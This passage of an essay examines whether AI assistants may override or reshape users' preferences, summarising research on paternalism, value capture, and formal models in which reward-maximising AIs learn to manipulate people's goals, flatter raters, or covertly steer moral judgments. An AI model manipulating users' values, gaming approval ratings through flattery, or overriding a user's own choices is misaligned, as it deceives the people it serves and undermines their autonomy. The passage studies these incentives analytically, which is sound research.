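The two men also disagreed about whether the clause was meant to rebut the charge of paternalism. Sunstein said that he and Thaler openly accept a mild paternalism, and that the clause limits what a paternalist may do. He compared a good nudge to a satellite navigation device, which gives drivers a better route than they would find themselves to a place they have chosen, so the paternalism is about means and not ends. Sugden replied that if hiring expertise makes the expert a paternalist, then a road atlas is a paternalist too, and the word has lost its meaning. Sugden's argument is stronger. A driver asks for directions and can ignore them. If the device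 took the wheel because the driver had missed a turning, few people would say it was just giving better directions.

Sunstein also saw a risk in treating people's later approval as decisive, citing the end of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the broken hero comes to love Big Brother. Ruan (2026) gives an economic version of this worry in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warning that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. An AI that changed the goals people judged it by could pass any test of efficiency.

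### The rational agent inside the person

To choose between Thomas's two judgments, a defender of the standard needs some account of what he would prefer if he made no errors. Economists who look for such an account treat the inconsistencies in a person's choices as mistakes and try to work out what she would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this method preference purification and argue that it assumes a rational agent with stable preferences inside the person, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Nobody has explained how the inner agent arrives at its preferences or shown that it exists.

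An experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler illustrates the difficulty. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it for the same sums. Both groups could go home with either a mug or cash, yet the median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The difference looks irrational, because it is hard to see why owning a mug for a few minutes should double its worth. But the experiment doesn't show whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers valued it too little.

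Mara's answers about her friends could vary in the same way. If asked how long she would delay the house to keep helping them, she might say a year. If asked how much sooner she would have to get the house before she would give up helping them, she might say two years. Her lending actually delays the house by fifteen months, so it is a flaw by the first answer but not by the second.

Better reasoning wouldn't necessarily remove the inconsistency. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like Joe, an ordinary man who tends to take whatever is displayed most prominently in a cafeteria. They ask whether the position of the cream cake would influence SuperReasoner too, and it is hard to see why it wouldn't. He knows everything about how the cake affects his health, but that doesn't settle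 how much he should value the pleasure of eating it compared with living longer, and seeing it first might still make him want it.

They grant that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Since everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, an adviser can identify the error without asking about the customer's deeper preferences. The customer's own ranking of the tariffs matches an objective one, from the lowest price to the highest. There is no such objective ranking for choosing between a mug and money, or between a friend and a house.

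Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends preference purification against this criticism. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. He argues that structural rationality can explain the aim of purification without supposing a rational agent inside anyone. On this view, an assistant could require Mara's two answers to agree, whatever produced them. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but it doesn't settle how she should reconcile the answers. She could choose one year, two, or something in between, and until she does, the assistant would have to choose for her.

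### When inconsistency costs little

An assistant might treat Mara's inconsistency as the flaw itself. Economists have long suspected that incoherent preferences cost people money. In theory, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would keep paying a little for each swap until she had nothing left. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig found little evidence that people who break the rules of consistent choice suffer for it in real life. Few people meet a trader who can exploit such preferences, and those who do can notice and stop trading.

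The Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambling, shows why inconsistent choices need not do people much harm. Infante and colleagues describe a version by the statistician Leonard Savage, in which people choose one gamble from each of two pairs.

| Situation | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
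| Second | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2,500,000 |

Many people take the safer gamble in the first situation and the riskier one in the second. This combination violates expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. In each situation, the two gambles share an 89% chance of the same result, which is $500,000 in the first situation and nothing in the second. If we ignore the shared part, both situations offer the same choice, so a consistent person takes the safer gamble both times or the riskier one both times, and the theory permits either.

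Taking the safer gamble twice is worth $555,000 on average ($500,000 + $55,000), and taking the riskier one twice is worth $945,000 ($695,000 + $250,000). The inconsistent pair is worth $750,000 ($500,000 + $250,000). Making a person cautious both times would remove her inconsistency but cost her $195,000 on average. She might think the extra safety is worth the money, but consistency alone would not have made her richer.

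Defenders of the efficiency standard can welcome this result. They judge a disposition by whether it helps people reach their goals, so they don't object to an inconsistency that does no harm. That is a fair reply, and it separates them from anyone who treats the axioms of choice theory as the test of a sound mind. It also helps Mara, because an assistant that follows the standard can't call her flawed merely for giving two answers about her friends. But the assistant has to measure harm against some goal, and her two answers give it no single figure to use. Inconsistency over the mugs is harmless partly because little depends on it. When someone's priorities are themselves inconsistent, the standard gives the assistant no way to measure how much harm the inconsistency does.

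### When the measure replaces the goal

Measuring someone's progress can also change what she is trying to achieve. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a European holiday that a relative of his had planned with two old friends, who both wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily targets. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The Fitbits showed a clear step count at all times but didn't measure the other things.

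Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, calls this value capture. Someone with rich or still-developing values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, and she lets that version take over her reasoning without adapting it to herself. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) reports that Nguyen has since written a book, *The Score*, subtitled "How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game".

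Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied what happened after *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants visited schools, read about their different missions and thought about what sort of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most assumed that they should get into the highest-ranked school they could. Schools that had served poor local communities fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants as a result, and most have since given up their distinctive missions. The schools responded to incentives, but Nguyen thinks that many students came to care about the rank itself.

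Capture doesn't require a reward. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its makers published it with a long report explaining how much it left out. Governments largely ignored the report and competed to rise in the ranking, although nothing concrete depended on their position.

A person can also be captured without noticing any change. Mara might still say that friendship matters to her, but if her assistant showed the projected date of her house purchase every time she opened her banking app, she might start to judge each week by whether the date had moved closer. Nguyen calls this application capture, in which a person describes her values as before but uses a number to decide whether she is living up to them.

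One defence of measurement is that many people want its effect. They buy a Fitbit because counting steps will make them walk, and they use a language-learning app because points keep them studying. Nguyen accepts that such tools help people overcome weakness of will and so can make them more autonomous. He also says that using a number as a rough guide isn't value capture if the person checks from time to time whether it still serves a richer goal. For example, someone who wears a Fitbit for her health and takes it off after a few months because her knees hurt is still in charge of how she uses it.

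Nguyen objects that off-the-shelf values, like off-the-shelf clothes, aren't made to fit anyone in particular. When he took up rock climbing, he measured himself by the usual difficulty scale and was miserable. He flourished once he began looking for elegant climbs and trying to move with control. He could change his aim because he noticed how climbing made him feel. Someone captured by the difficulty scale would have kept climbing harder routes and hating them. This objection holds even if the person freely chose the measure.

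Nguyen's distinction suggests how an assistant should use Mara's fifteen-month figure. If it shows her the figure when she asks, and she weighs it against everything else, she controls how the figure guides her. If it instead blocks loans whenever the date slips, she has no occasion to ask whether the figure still reflects what she wants. She would have to notice the problem and complain, and by then she might have adopted the assistant's score as her own.

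### What people will pay to decide for themselves

Efficiency covers only what people get from a decision, but people may also care who makes it. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to measure how much people value making the decision themselves. The experiment had to separate the wish to be in charge from the belief that one would choose better.

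In the first part, subjects played ten rounds of a game in pairs. One player, the principal, began with the right to run a project and could pass it to the other player, the agent. Whoever held the right chose an effort level and one of two versions of the project, one better for the principal and the other better for the agent. More effort made success more likely but cost more. Each player privately recorded both choices before learning who would decide. The principal also set a minimum effort for the agent. If the agent's recorded effort reached that minimum, the agent took over. Otherwise, the principal kept control.

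At the minimum, the principal is indifferent between keeping the right and giving it up. She is comparing two lotteries, meaning two sets of possible payments with their probabilities. Her own choices produce the control lottery, and the agent's choices produce the delegation lottery.

In the second part, Bartling and colleagues offered the principals the same lotteries with no mention of the game and asked what sure sum each was worth to them. If a principal cared only about the payments, the two lotteries should be worth the same, because she had been indifferent between them. If she also cared about being in charge, she would have given up the right only for a better lottery. So at the point of indifference:

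value of the control lottery + value of deciding = value of the delegation lottery

On average, the principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries. Someone whose own project was worth $100 would hand it over only for prospects worth about $117. Most subjects placed a positive value on making the decision themselves, and the result appeared in all ten versions of the game. Because each principal supplied both valuations, the difference doesn't come from her attitude to risk or from pessimism about what the agent would do.

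The value of deciding rose with the stakes. It also rose when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's. This matters for a benevolent assistant, because the subjects didn't accept less in return for giving up control to someone who wanted what they wanted. A later study in France and Japan, *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), again found that people value control for its own sake. It tested three possible motives: independence from others, power and self-reliance. Only self-reliance made a significant difference in either country.

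A defender of the standard can account for this result by treating control as one more goal and giving it a monetary value. If Mara valued her own control at 16.7%, she would be as happy saving 8,000 a year by her own decisions as saving about 9,340 under the assistant's. The assistant's plan would save 10,000, so it would still come out ahead. If the house is her only other goal, the value of control found in the experiment protects her autonomy less than its defenders might hope.

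But the house isn't Mara's only goal, and 16.7% is an average from laboratory games about money. The experiment also measured something milder than an override, because the principals chose whether to hand over control and on what terms, and nobody tried to change what they wanted. Bartling and colleagues did not measure how much more people would demand in return for losing control without a choice, or for having their wants changed. The price people put on control also doesn't bear on Feinberg's argument, since in his view Mara's authority over her life is hers whether or not she enjoys using it.

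### Judging means and judging ends

The efficiency standard works best for things a person values only as a means to something else. Suppose Mara keeps her house fund in an account that pays 1% interest when the same bank offers an equally safe and convenient one that pays 3%. She has no loyalty to the first account. Moving the money would let her buy the house sooner without giving up anything she values, so the assistant can confidently call her choice a mistake. A habit can be a mistake in the same way, such as forgetting to pay credit card bills on time and incurring late fees.

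Few character traits affect only one goal. Mara's generosity affects when she can buy a house, but it also affects who her friends are, what she thinks of herself and what she can expect if she loses her job. She values some of these things for their own sake. An assistant that treats her generosity only as a flawed means to a house is also judging those other ends, because it gives them no weight. Mara could also buy the house sooner if she stopped taking the long train ride to visit her mother, but nobody would call those visits a flaw in her reasoning.

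Judging correctness by how well people reach their stated goals deliberately leaves the goals themselves unevaluated, which is sometimes dangerous. Someone with an eating disorder may state a target weight that would kill her, and an assistant following the standard strictly would have to treat her remaining appetite as a flaw. Stanovich thought that a full account of rationality has to evaluate people's goals as well as how well they pursue them. Defenders could count only goals that a person would endorse on reflection or with better information, but the standard would then depend on the disputed tests of endorsement and idealisation that it seemed to avoid. If experts chose the goals instead, defenders would have to explain why the experts' ranking should count.

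Defenders could also keep the standard strict but apply it only where a person has already settled her goals. It would still cover much of what an assistant can do for Mara, such as working out what her loans cost, finding savings she won't miss, and warning her when two of her plans can't both succeed. She can use this help to decide how much to lend.

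## What if the AI can change the goals it is judged by?

An assistant that talks to Mara every day for years will affect what she wants, even if nobody designed it to. If its developers judged it by the efficiency standard, it could improve its record either by getting her a house or by getting her to care less about owning one.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They introduce it with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant has to choose between her earlier request, a self-binding directive, and her present one.

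Now suppose the assistant's developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It might have learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She would then eat badly without guilt and sincerely approve of her assistant, although she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request.

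### A person whose scores can change

Engineers often model an AI that acts over time as a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over some number of steps, called the horizon. For Mara's assistant, the states might be her bank balances, the actions might be moving money or doing nothing, and the score might be the amount she saves each month.

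Carroll and colleagues add a person who can change. In their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, she always has a "cognitive state", written *θ*. It includes everything about her that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and an action by the AI can change the world, the person or both.

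A reward function scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. The present Mara can judge how bad it would be to live contentedly as a miser, and if she became one, she could judge how foolish her old life looks. A month of lending therefore has two scores, one from the present Mara and one from the miser she could become.

Changing a person's goals does no harm if the person would choose the same policy before and after the change. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Someone then has to decide which of the person's wishes count, and further facts about the person won't settle this. The ambiguity remains even though the AI in the model already knows all of the person's reward functions and how its actions would change them, and so avoids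 the difficulty of inferring values from behaviour that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

### Converting Bob

Bob is not a conspiracy theorist, but an AI could turn him into one. At each step, the AI either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer at the next step, or does nothing, which keeps him in his ordinary state or returns him to it. The table gives the score for each action in each of Bob's two cognitive states.

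| Who scores the step | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | +100 |

Ordinary Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he becomes a believer, while the believer always wants to see it, even if he stops believing. No policy is best for both, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the AI's designers score each step by Bob's wishes at that step. Doing nothing for *n* steps scores 10*n*. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 at the first step, while he is still his ordinary self, and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100*n* − 200.

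| Number of steps | Always doing nothing | Always showing him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

If an AI is judged at each step by the goals the person has at that time, then once there are more than two steps, its best policy is to change those goals. Nobody has to program it to do this. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, which improves a system's behaviour by rewarding its successes, are judged in roughly this way, because they count each click as it comes in, even if the user's preferences have changed by then.

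Scoring Bob's first exposure far below −100, to reflect how appalled he might be by conversion, only delays the result. At −1,000, converting him still gives the higher total from the thirteenth step on. Carroll and colleagues consider letting ordinary Bob lower his score in proportion to the horizon, so that conversion never gives the higher total. They reply that the believer would then have to be allowed to raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

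The argument that converting Bob is right because he ends up more satisfied overall assumes that scores from different moments can be added together, and that a point from ordinary Bob is worth the same as a point from the believer. Philosophers dispute both. The second is especially doubtful here because the AI's own action created the person who gives the high scores.

### Holding people to their first wishes

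Scoring everything by Bob's initial wishes protects him only if he is in his ordinary state when the AI meets him. Ordinary Bob gives every exposure −100, so the AI leaves him alone. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories, the AI will keep showing them to him, and if he returns to his ordinary state, it will convert him again over his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because while he is a believer he will ask for more of the same.

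They give a more familiar case in which a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user named Charlie, who at first approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot kept serving those preferences, it would encourage the patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own. Similarly, an assistant that recorded Mara's wish for a house when she was 28 might still be guarding the house fund when she was 45 and wanted to spend the money on something else.

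Scoring by initial wishes can also lead an AI to change a person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man they call Derek, who wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he lives as a poet, he finds that he hates it. Since his initial wishes favour poetry, the best policy is to push him into that life and keep encouraging him to stay, even though he scores each step at −10 once he is living it. One can easily construct similar cases in which the person ends up arbitrarily miserable.

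Carroll and colleagues call this result undesirable but say readers may disagree. Derek did say he wanted to write whether or not it made him happy, and people sometimes thank a teacher who kept them working at something they hated. His case is still awkward for anyone who hoped that judging an AI by people's initial wishes would give it no incentive to change those people.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

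Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which are rules for adding up the scores. The table shows what the best policy under each rule would do with Bob and Derek. Bob starts out as his ordinary self, with more than two steps left, and Derek starts out ambitious.

| Objective | Whose wishes count | What happens to Bob | What happens to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | AI converts him | AI leaves him alone |
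| Final reward | The person's at the end | AI converts him | AI pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | AI leaves him alone | AI pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the AI | AI leaves him alone | AI pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | AI leaves him alone | AI leaves him alone |
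| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | AI leaves him alone | AI pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks as correct | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | All that he could come to have, each compared with doing nothing | AI leaves him alone | AI leaves him alone |

Final reward gives the AI the most freedom to manipulate, because the person's earlier objections don't count. The AI would convert Bob even if there were only one step. Carroll and colleagues think the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, since people rate a response after it has had its effect on them. A chatbot could earn a good rating by flattering them or hiding information.

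Judging the AI by the wishes a person would have had without it avoids lock-in, because those wishes can develop. But they may develop badly, and the AI gets no credit under this rule for helping the person do better. The rule doesn't help Derek, because he would have kept his ambition if the AI had left him alone.

The privileged reward objective suits anyone who thinks an AI should serve a person's true or ideal self, as in Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. The rule is sound if the designer has picked the right self, but the model doesn't show which self that is. Even a good choice may not protect that self. For example, if the designer decides that the ambitious Derek is the true one, the AI's best policy is to turn him into the unhappy poet.

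Only two rules protect both men, and under both the AI does nothing. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the drawback of this protection with the example of Diana, who lies tired on her couch, scrolling through bad news on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or it can do nothing. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has energy, she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired and would rather it didn't.

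In the model, Diana has the same scores as Bob, and each action has the same effects on her as on him. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only the scores can do both. Any rule that gets Diana off the couch also makes Bob a conspiracy theorist. The relevant difference is what the AI does to them, which the model doesn't record. Carroll and colleagues agree that a better model could in principle record it, but they doubt that anyone could list everything relevant for a system that has to deal with all of life. They also leave open whether nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reason to want to rest.

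If an assistant pressed Mara to become thriftier, she might give it much the same scores, complaining at first and feeling grateful later. Its developers would probably compare her to Diana, but before the change Mara might compare herself to Bob.

### Why looking further ahead doesn't solve it

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about situations with two possible reward functions, where chance plays no part. The person starts with one, and the AI has an action that permanently switches her to the other. Suppose some policy would earn a higher long-run average reward per step after the switch than any policy could earn without it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward will make the switch.

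Changing a person's values can raise an AI's score because the loss is temporary and the gain lasts for as long as the person lives with the change. Suppose an assistant is judged by the sum of Mara's monthly ratings. She rates her months at 6 out of 10 on average, and nothing the assistant could do would raise that while she remains generous. If it pressed her for a year to stop lending, she would rate those twelve months at 2 each, but afterwards she would be thrifty for good and rate her months at 7. The year of pressure would lower the total by 48 points and each later month would add one, so the assistant would make up the loss four years after the pressure ended. Over thirty years, including the year of pressure, the total would be 300 points higher than if she had stayed generous.

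This calculation gives the same result whether Mara's life has improved or she has merely become easier to please. The theorem also doesn't cover every kind of influence. Bob's scores follow the same pattern, but the theorem doesn't apply to him because he returns to his ordinary state when the AI does nothing.

Developers could shorten the AI's horizon. That rules out schemes that take many steps and removes the incentive for others whose rewards would come too late to count. However, some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, which lures people with misleading headlines, gets clicks at once but loses the user's trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon can take that loss into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that the same change might let a system learn how to make viewers addicted,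 which takes time.

The effect of the horizon can reverse more than once. In one constructed example, the AI can't influence the person within a single step. With two to five steps it can, but it gains nothing by doing so. Influencing her is the best policy with six to fifteen steps, but not with sixteen or more. A developer who tested only the shortest and longest horizons would miss the problem.

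### When the safest rule is to do nothing

The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, considers only policies that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguously desirable. These policies score at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. From this group, ParetoUD selects a policy whose score under one reward function cannot be raised without lowering its score under another.

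This rule permits influence that all the person's possible selves would welcome. A good tutoring program, for example, might change a student a great deal, yet no earlier or later version of her would rather have gone without it. The rule is also the only one of the eight objectives that guarantees no possible self ends up with a lower score because the AI exists.

Doing nothing always passes the test because it is as good as itself, and often it is the only option that passes. Over three steps, ordinary Bob gives doing nothing a total score of 30. A single exposure would replace one of his +10s with −100 and bring the total to −80, so his scores alone rule out any exposure, however much the believer would enjoy it. For the same reason, the AI may not get Diana off the couch under this rule.

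The rule can also block help that a person has asked for. Suppose Mara wants her assistant to move part of her salary into a house fund. If she could become someone who thinks that money belongs to friends in need, that possible Mara would rate the fund as worse than doing nothing, and the assistant would have to refuse. It would be putting the judgment of a self who may never exist above that of an actual competent adult. Anyone who defends Mara's authority over her own life should find this almost as troubling as an override.

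The rule also doesn't prevent everything that looks like manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. ParetoUD recommends frightening him even though his scores are lowered to account for the worry. Carroll and colleagues classify this outcome as hard to assess. They name as a limitation that people in their model score actions and results but can't directly object to how an AI changed their wishes.

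The rule also depends on what counts as doing nothing. A news feed has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the neutral choice in their clickbait example, but say this is somewhat arbitrary. If Mara's assistant has sent her a summary of unpaid loans every month for five years, it isn't clear whether doing nothing means sending the next one or stopping.

They conclude that designers must either limit the AI to help that is unambiguously good, and risk doing too little, or judge which kinds of influence are acceptable, and risk getting it wrong. They add that if an AI could do nothing unambiguously good in some setting, its designers should ask whether to build it at all.

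### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, look for a position between these options. They think that influence on people's preferences is natural and unavoidable, and that requiring unambiguous desirability would usually mean telling an AI to do nothing. They propose that an AI should try to improve a person's well-being within several constraints, including a limit on how far it may shift her preferences.

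The constraint compares how the person's preferences would be expected to develop with the AI against how they would develop under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. The gap between the two at each step is the AI's influence at that moment. The sum of these gaps must stay within a budget, *B*, and no single gap may exceed a cap, *δ*.

Suppose we measure Mara's generosity by the share of her spare money that she would like to lend, and that without the assistant it would stay at 20%. With the assistant, it falls to 19% in the first month, 18% in the second and 17% from the third month on. The gap is 1 percentage point in the first month, 2 in the second and 3 in each later month. If the cap is 5 and the budget is 30, the assistant uses up the budget after eleven months.

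The rule is strict because the sum counts a gap again at every step, so even a small lasting change will exhaust any fixed budget if the period is long enough. This would protect Mara from an assistant that tried to make her permanently thrifty, but it would also stop an assistant from helping a compulsive gambler permanently lose the urge, unless the baseline already included such help.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written, it limits the distance from the baseline, so the assistant could shift Mara by the full five points in the first month. Their formula also compares average outcomes, so an assistant equally likely to make her ten points more generous or ten points less generous might count as having no influence. Both faults look fixable.

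Choosing the numbers is harder. Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of the budget, the cap, the baseline and the way of measuring distance, and say that each choice involves value judgments. They suggest that the right baseline in education might be a human tutor instead of no intervention. If the baseline for Mara were a human financial adviser who would have talked her down to 15%, her assistant could do the same without using any of its budget.

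The budget also doesn't account for how the change comes about. If Mara decides to lend less after seeing that unpaid loans delay her house by fifteen months, the shift counts as much as one produced by months of covert hints. Kanwal and Tran partly address this difference with a separate constraint that an AI must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. Another of their constraints depends on whether she would endorse the whole course of events at the end, but by then the AI may have helped form her opinion.

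Even so, a budget has an advantage over a rule that relies on the AI's judgment. If the assistant is wrong about Mara, a limit on its influence also limits the damage. The assistant could still tell her things, argue with her and nudge her a little, which a strict rule of doing nothing might forbid.

### Can a chatbot change moral judgments?

Bob and Derek are only examples, and their AIs have whatever powers the model gives them, but some studies have tested whether existing chatbots can change people's beliefs. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion, describes one by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a language model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, the opposite of Bob's conversion. Costello and colleagues partly attributed this to the model's familiarity with obscure versions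 of these theories that a human opponent probably wouldn't know.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral judgments, which might be harder to move than factual beliefs. The 53 participants were at the University of Hong Kong, and their average age was just under 23. They rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

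After rating each scenario, a participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for one of the two at random if it was exactly 5. For the other four, the chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the scenario again, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later. The averages below come from these 47, 26 of whom had given at least one low rating that the chatbot tried to raise.

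| Scenarios | Participants | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter judgment | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient judgment | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Participants didn't discuss the scenario | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

In five minutes, the low ratings rose by about one and a quarter points and the high ones fell by half a point. Neither shift had faded two weeks later. Teng and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which people's conformity to other people's opinions lasted no more than three days, but their own study had no human persuaders for comparison.

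The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than the table suggests, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, even if nobody has talked to them. Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the undiscussed scenarios into those with high and low first ratings. Neither group changed noticeably within the session, so the immediate effect holds up fairly well. By the follow-up, however, the high ratings had fallen in the undiscussed scenarios too. Teng and colleagues still conclude that the persuasion lasted, since the ratings the chatbot had changed did not return to where they began. But some of those ratings would probably have moved the same way without the chatbot.

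Their overall measure of persuasion has a related weakness. For discussed scenarios, it counts any move in the chatbot's direction as positive, whether up or down. For undiscussed ones, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so drift towards the middle from both ends cancels out. This makes the difference between discussed and undiscussed scenarios at two weeks look larger than it should.

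The comparison also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's persuasion from the effect of thinking about the scenario for five minutes. A second chatbot that discussed the scenarios without taking a side would have tested that. Teng and colleagues chose moderately severe scenarios so that judgments could shift in either direction, and in a pilot study people rated their confidence in these judgments at only about 4 or 5 out of 9 on average. Shifting an uncertain opinion about an imaginary manager is different from changing a person's core values. The chatbot had a small and inconsistent effect on how severely participants would punish the wrongdoer, and the researchers didn't measure how participants behaved in their own lives.

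Participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but someone can notice pressure and still like the chatbot. The researchers don't report asking participants whether they noticed.

The chatbot was instructed to present itself as a neutral coach and never reveal which way it was steering people. It was supposed to ask about their reasons and raise relevant considerations, but chiefly those that favoured its side. Jones and Bergen distinguish rational persuasion, which is open about its reasons, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They add that the line may not be sharp, and give the selective use of facts as an example. An assistant that showed Mara every unpaid loan but none of the kindnesses she received in return would be using facts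 selectively in this way.

### Influence that people welcome

Ordinary assistants aren't instructed to change people's minds, but some users hand over their judgment without any pressure. *Who's in Charge?* used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. In the paper's own checks, the classifier came within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, on a four-level scale from none to severe.

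The study looked for conversations that might distort someone's beliefs about reality, lead them to delegate moral judgments to the assistant, or lead them to hand over decisions that depend on their values. It mostly measured the potential for these effects, because a transcript seldom shows what a person values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three and appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million chatbot conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily.

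About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% in software development. Mara's question about whether to lend to a friend again would belong in the riskier area. Users who delegated moral judgment typically asked the assistant outright whether they were in the wrong, and it gave verdicts on their partners, such as "toxic" or "narcissistic". The users seldom disputed these verdicts.

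Signs that distortion had actually happened were rarer, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Some users sent partners or relatives messages the assistant had drafted, and soon regretted it because the words didn't feel like theirs. The study found no such signs for value judgments, but it could detect a change only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. A person who has taken on an assistant's values, as Bob takes on his new beliefs, has no reason to complain.

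In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which responses people favour and that developers use to train chatbots. Although this model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more potential for distortion.

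Carroll and colleagues' analysis would lead one to expect this, since approval given at the time doesn't reveal whether an assistant has served people's wishes or shaped them. But the ratings don't prove that the assistant changed anyone. People who want their suspicions confirmed will approve of an assistant that confirms them, and *Who's in Charge?* notes that many people may simply want to defer. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the study does not identify the cause, since the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed.

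A developer who trained an assistant on such ratings would still reward the behaviour, whatever caused it. Mara might give a thumbs-up to an assistant that told her which friends to drop, and only find out a year later whether she missed them.

None of this shows whether using chatbots makes people better off. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a well-being app called Flourish on students in a randomised trial at several institutions. The trial counted everyone assigned the app, however little they used it, so the results weren't skewed towards keen users who might have been in a better mood anyway. The app mainly benefited positive emotions, supporting calmer ones and protecting against a decline in some livelier ones.

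That result is about having the app, and it doesn't show whether people are better off following a chatbot's advice on a particular personal decision. To test that for cases like Mara's, researchers could randomly give some people advice about lending to friends and others none, then track both groups long enough to see what happened to their savings and friendships. They would also need to ask participants beforehand what would count as a good outcome, because the advice might change their answers.

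## What would make a change to someone's values legitimate?

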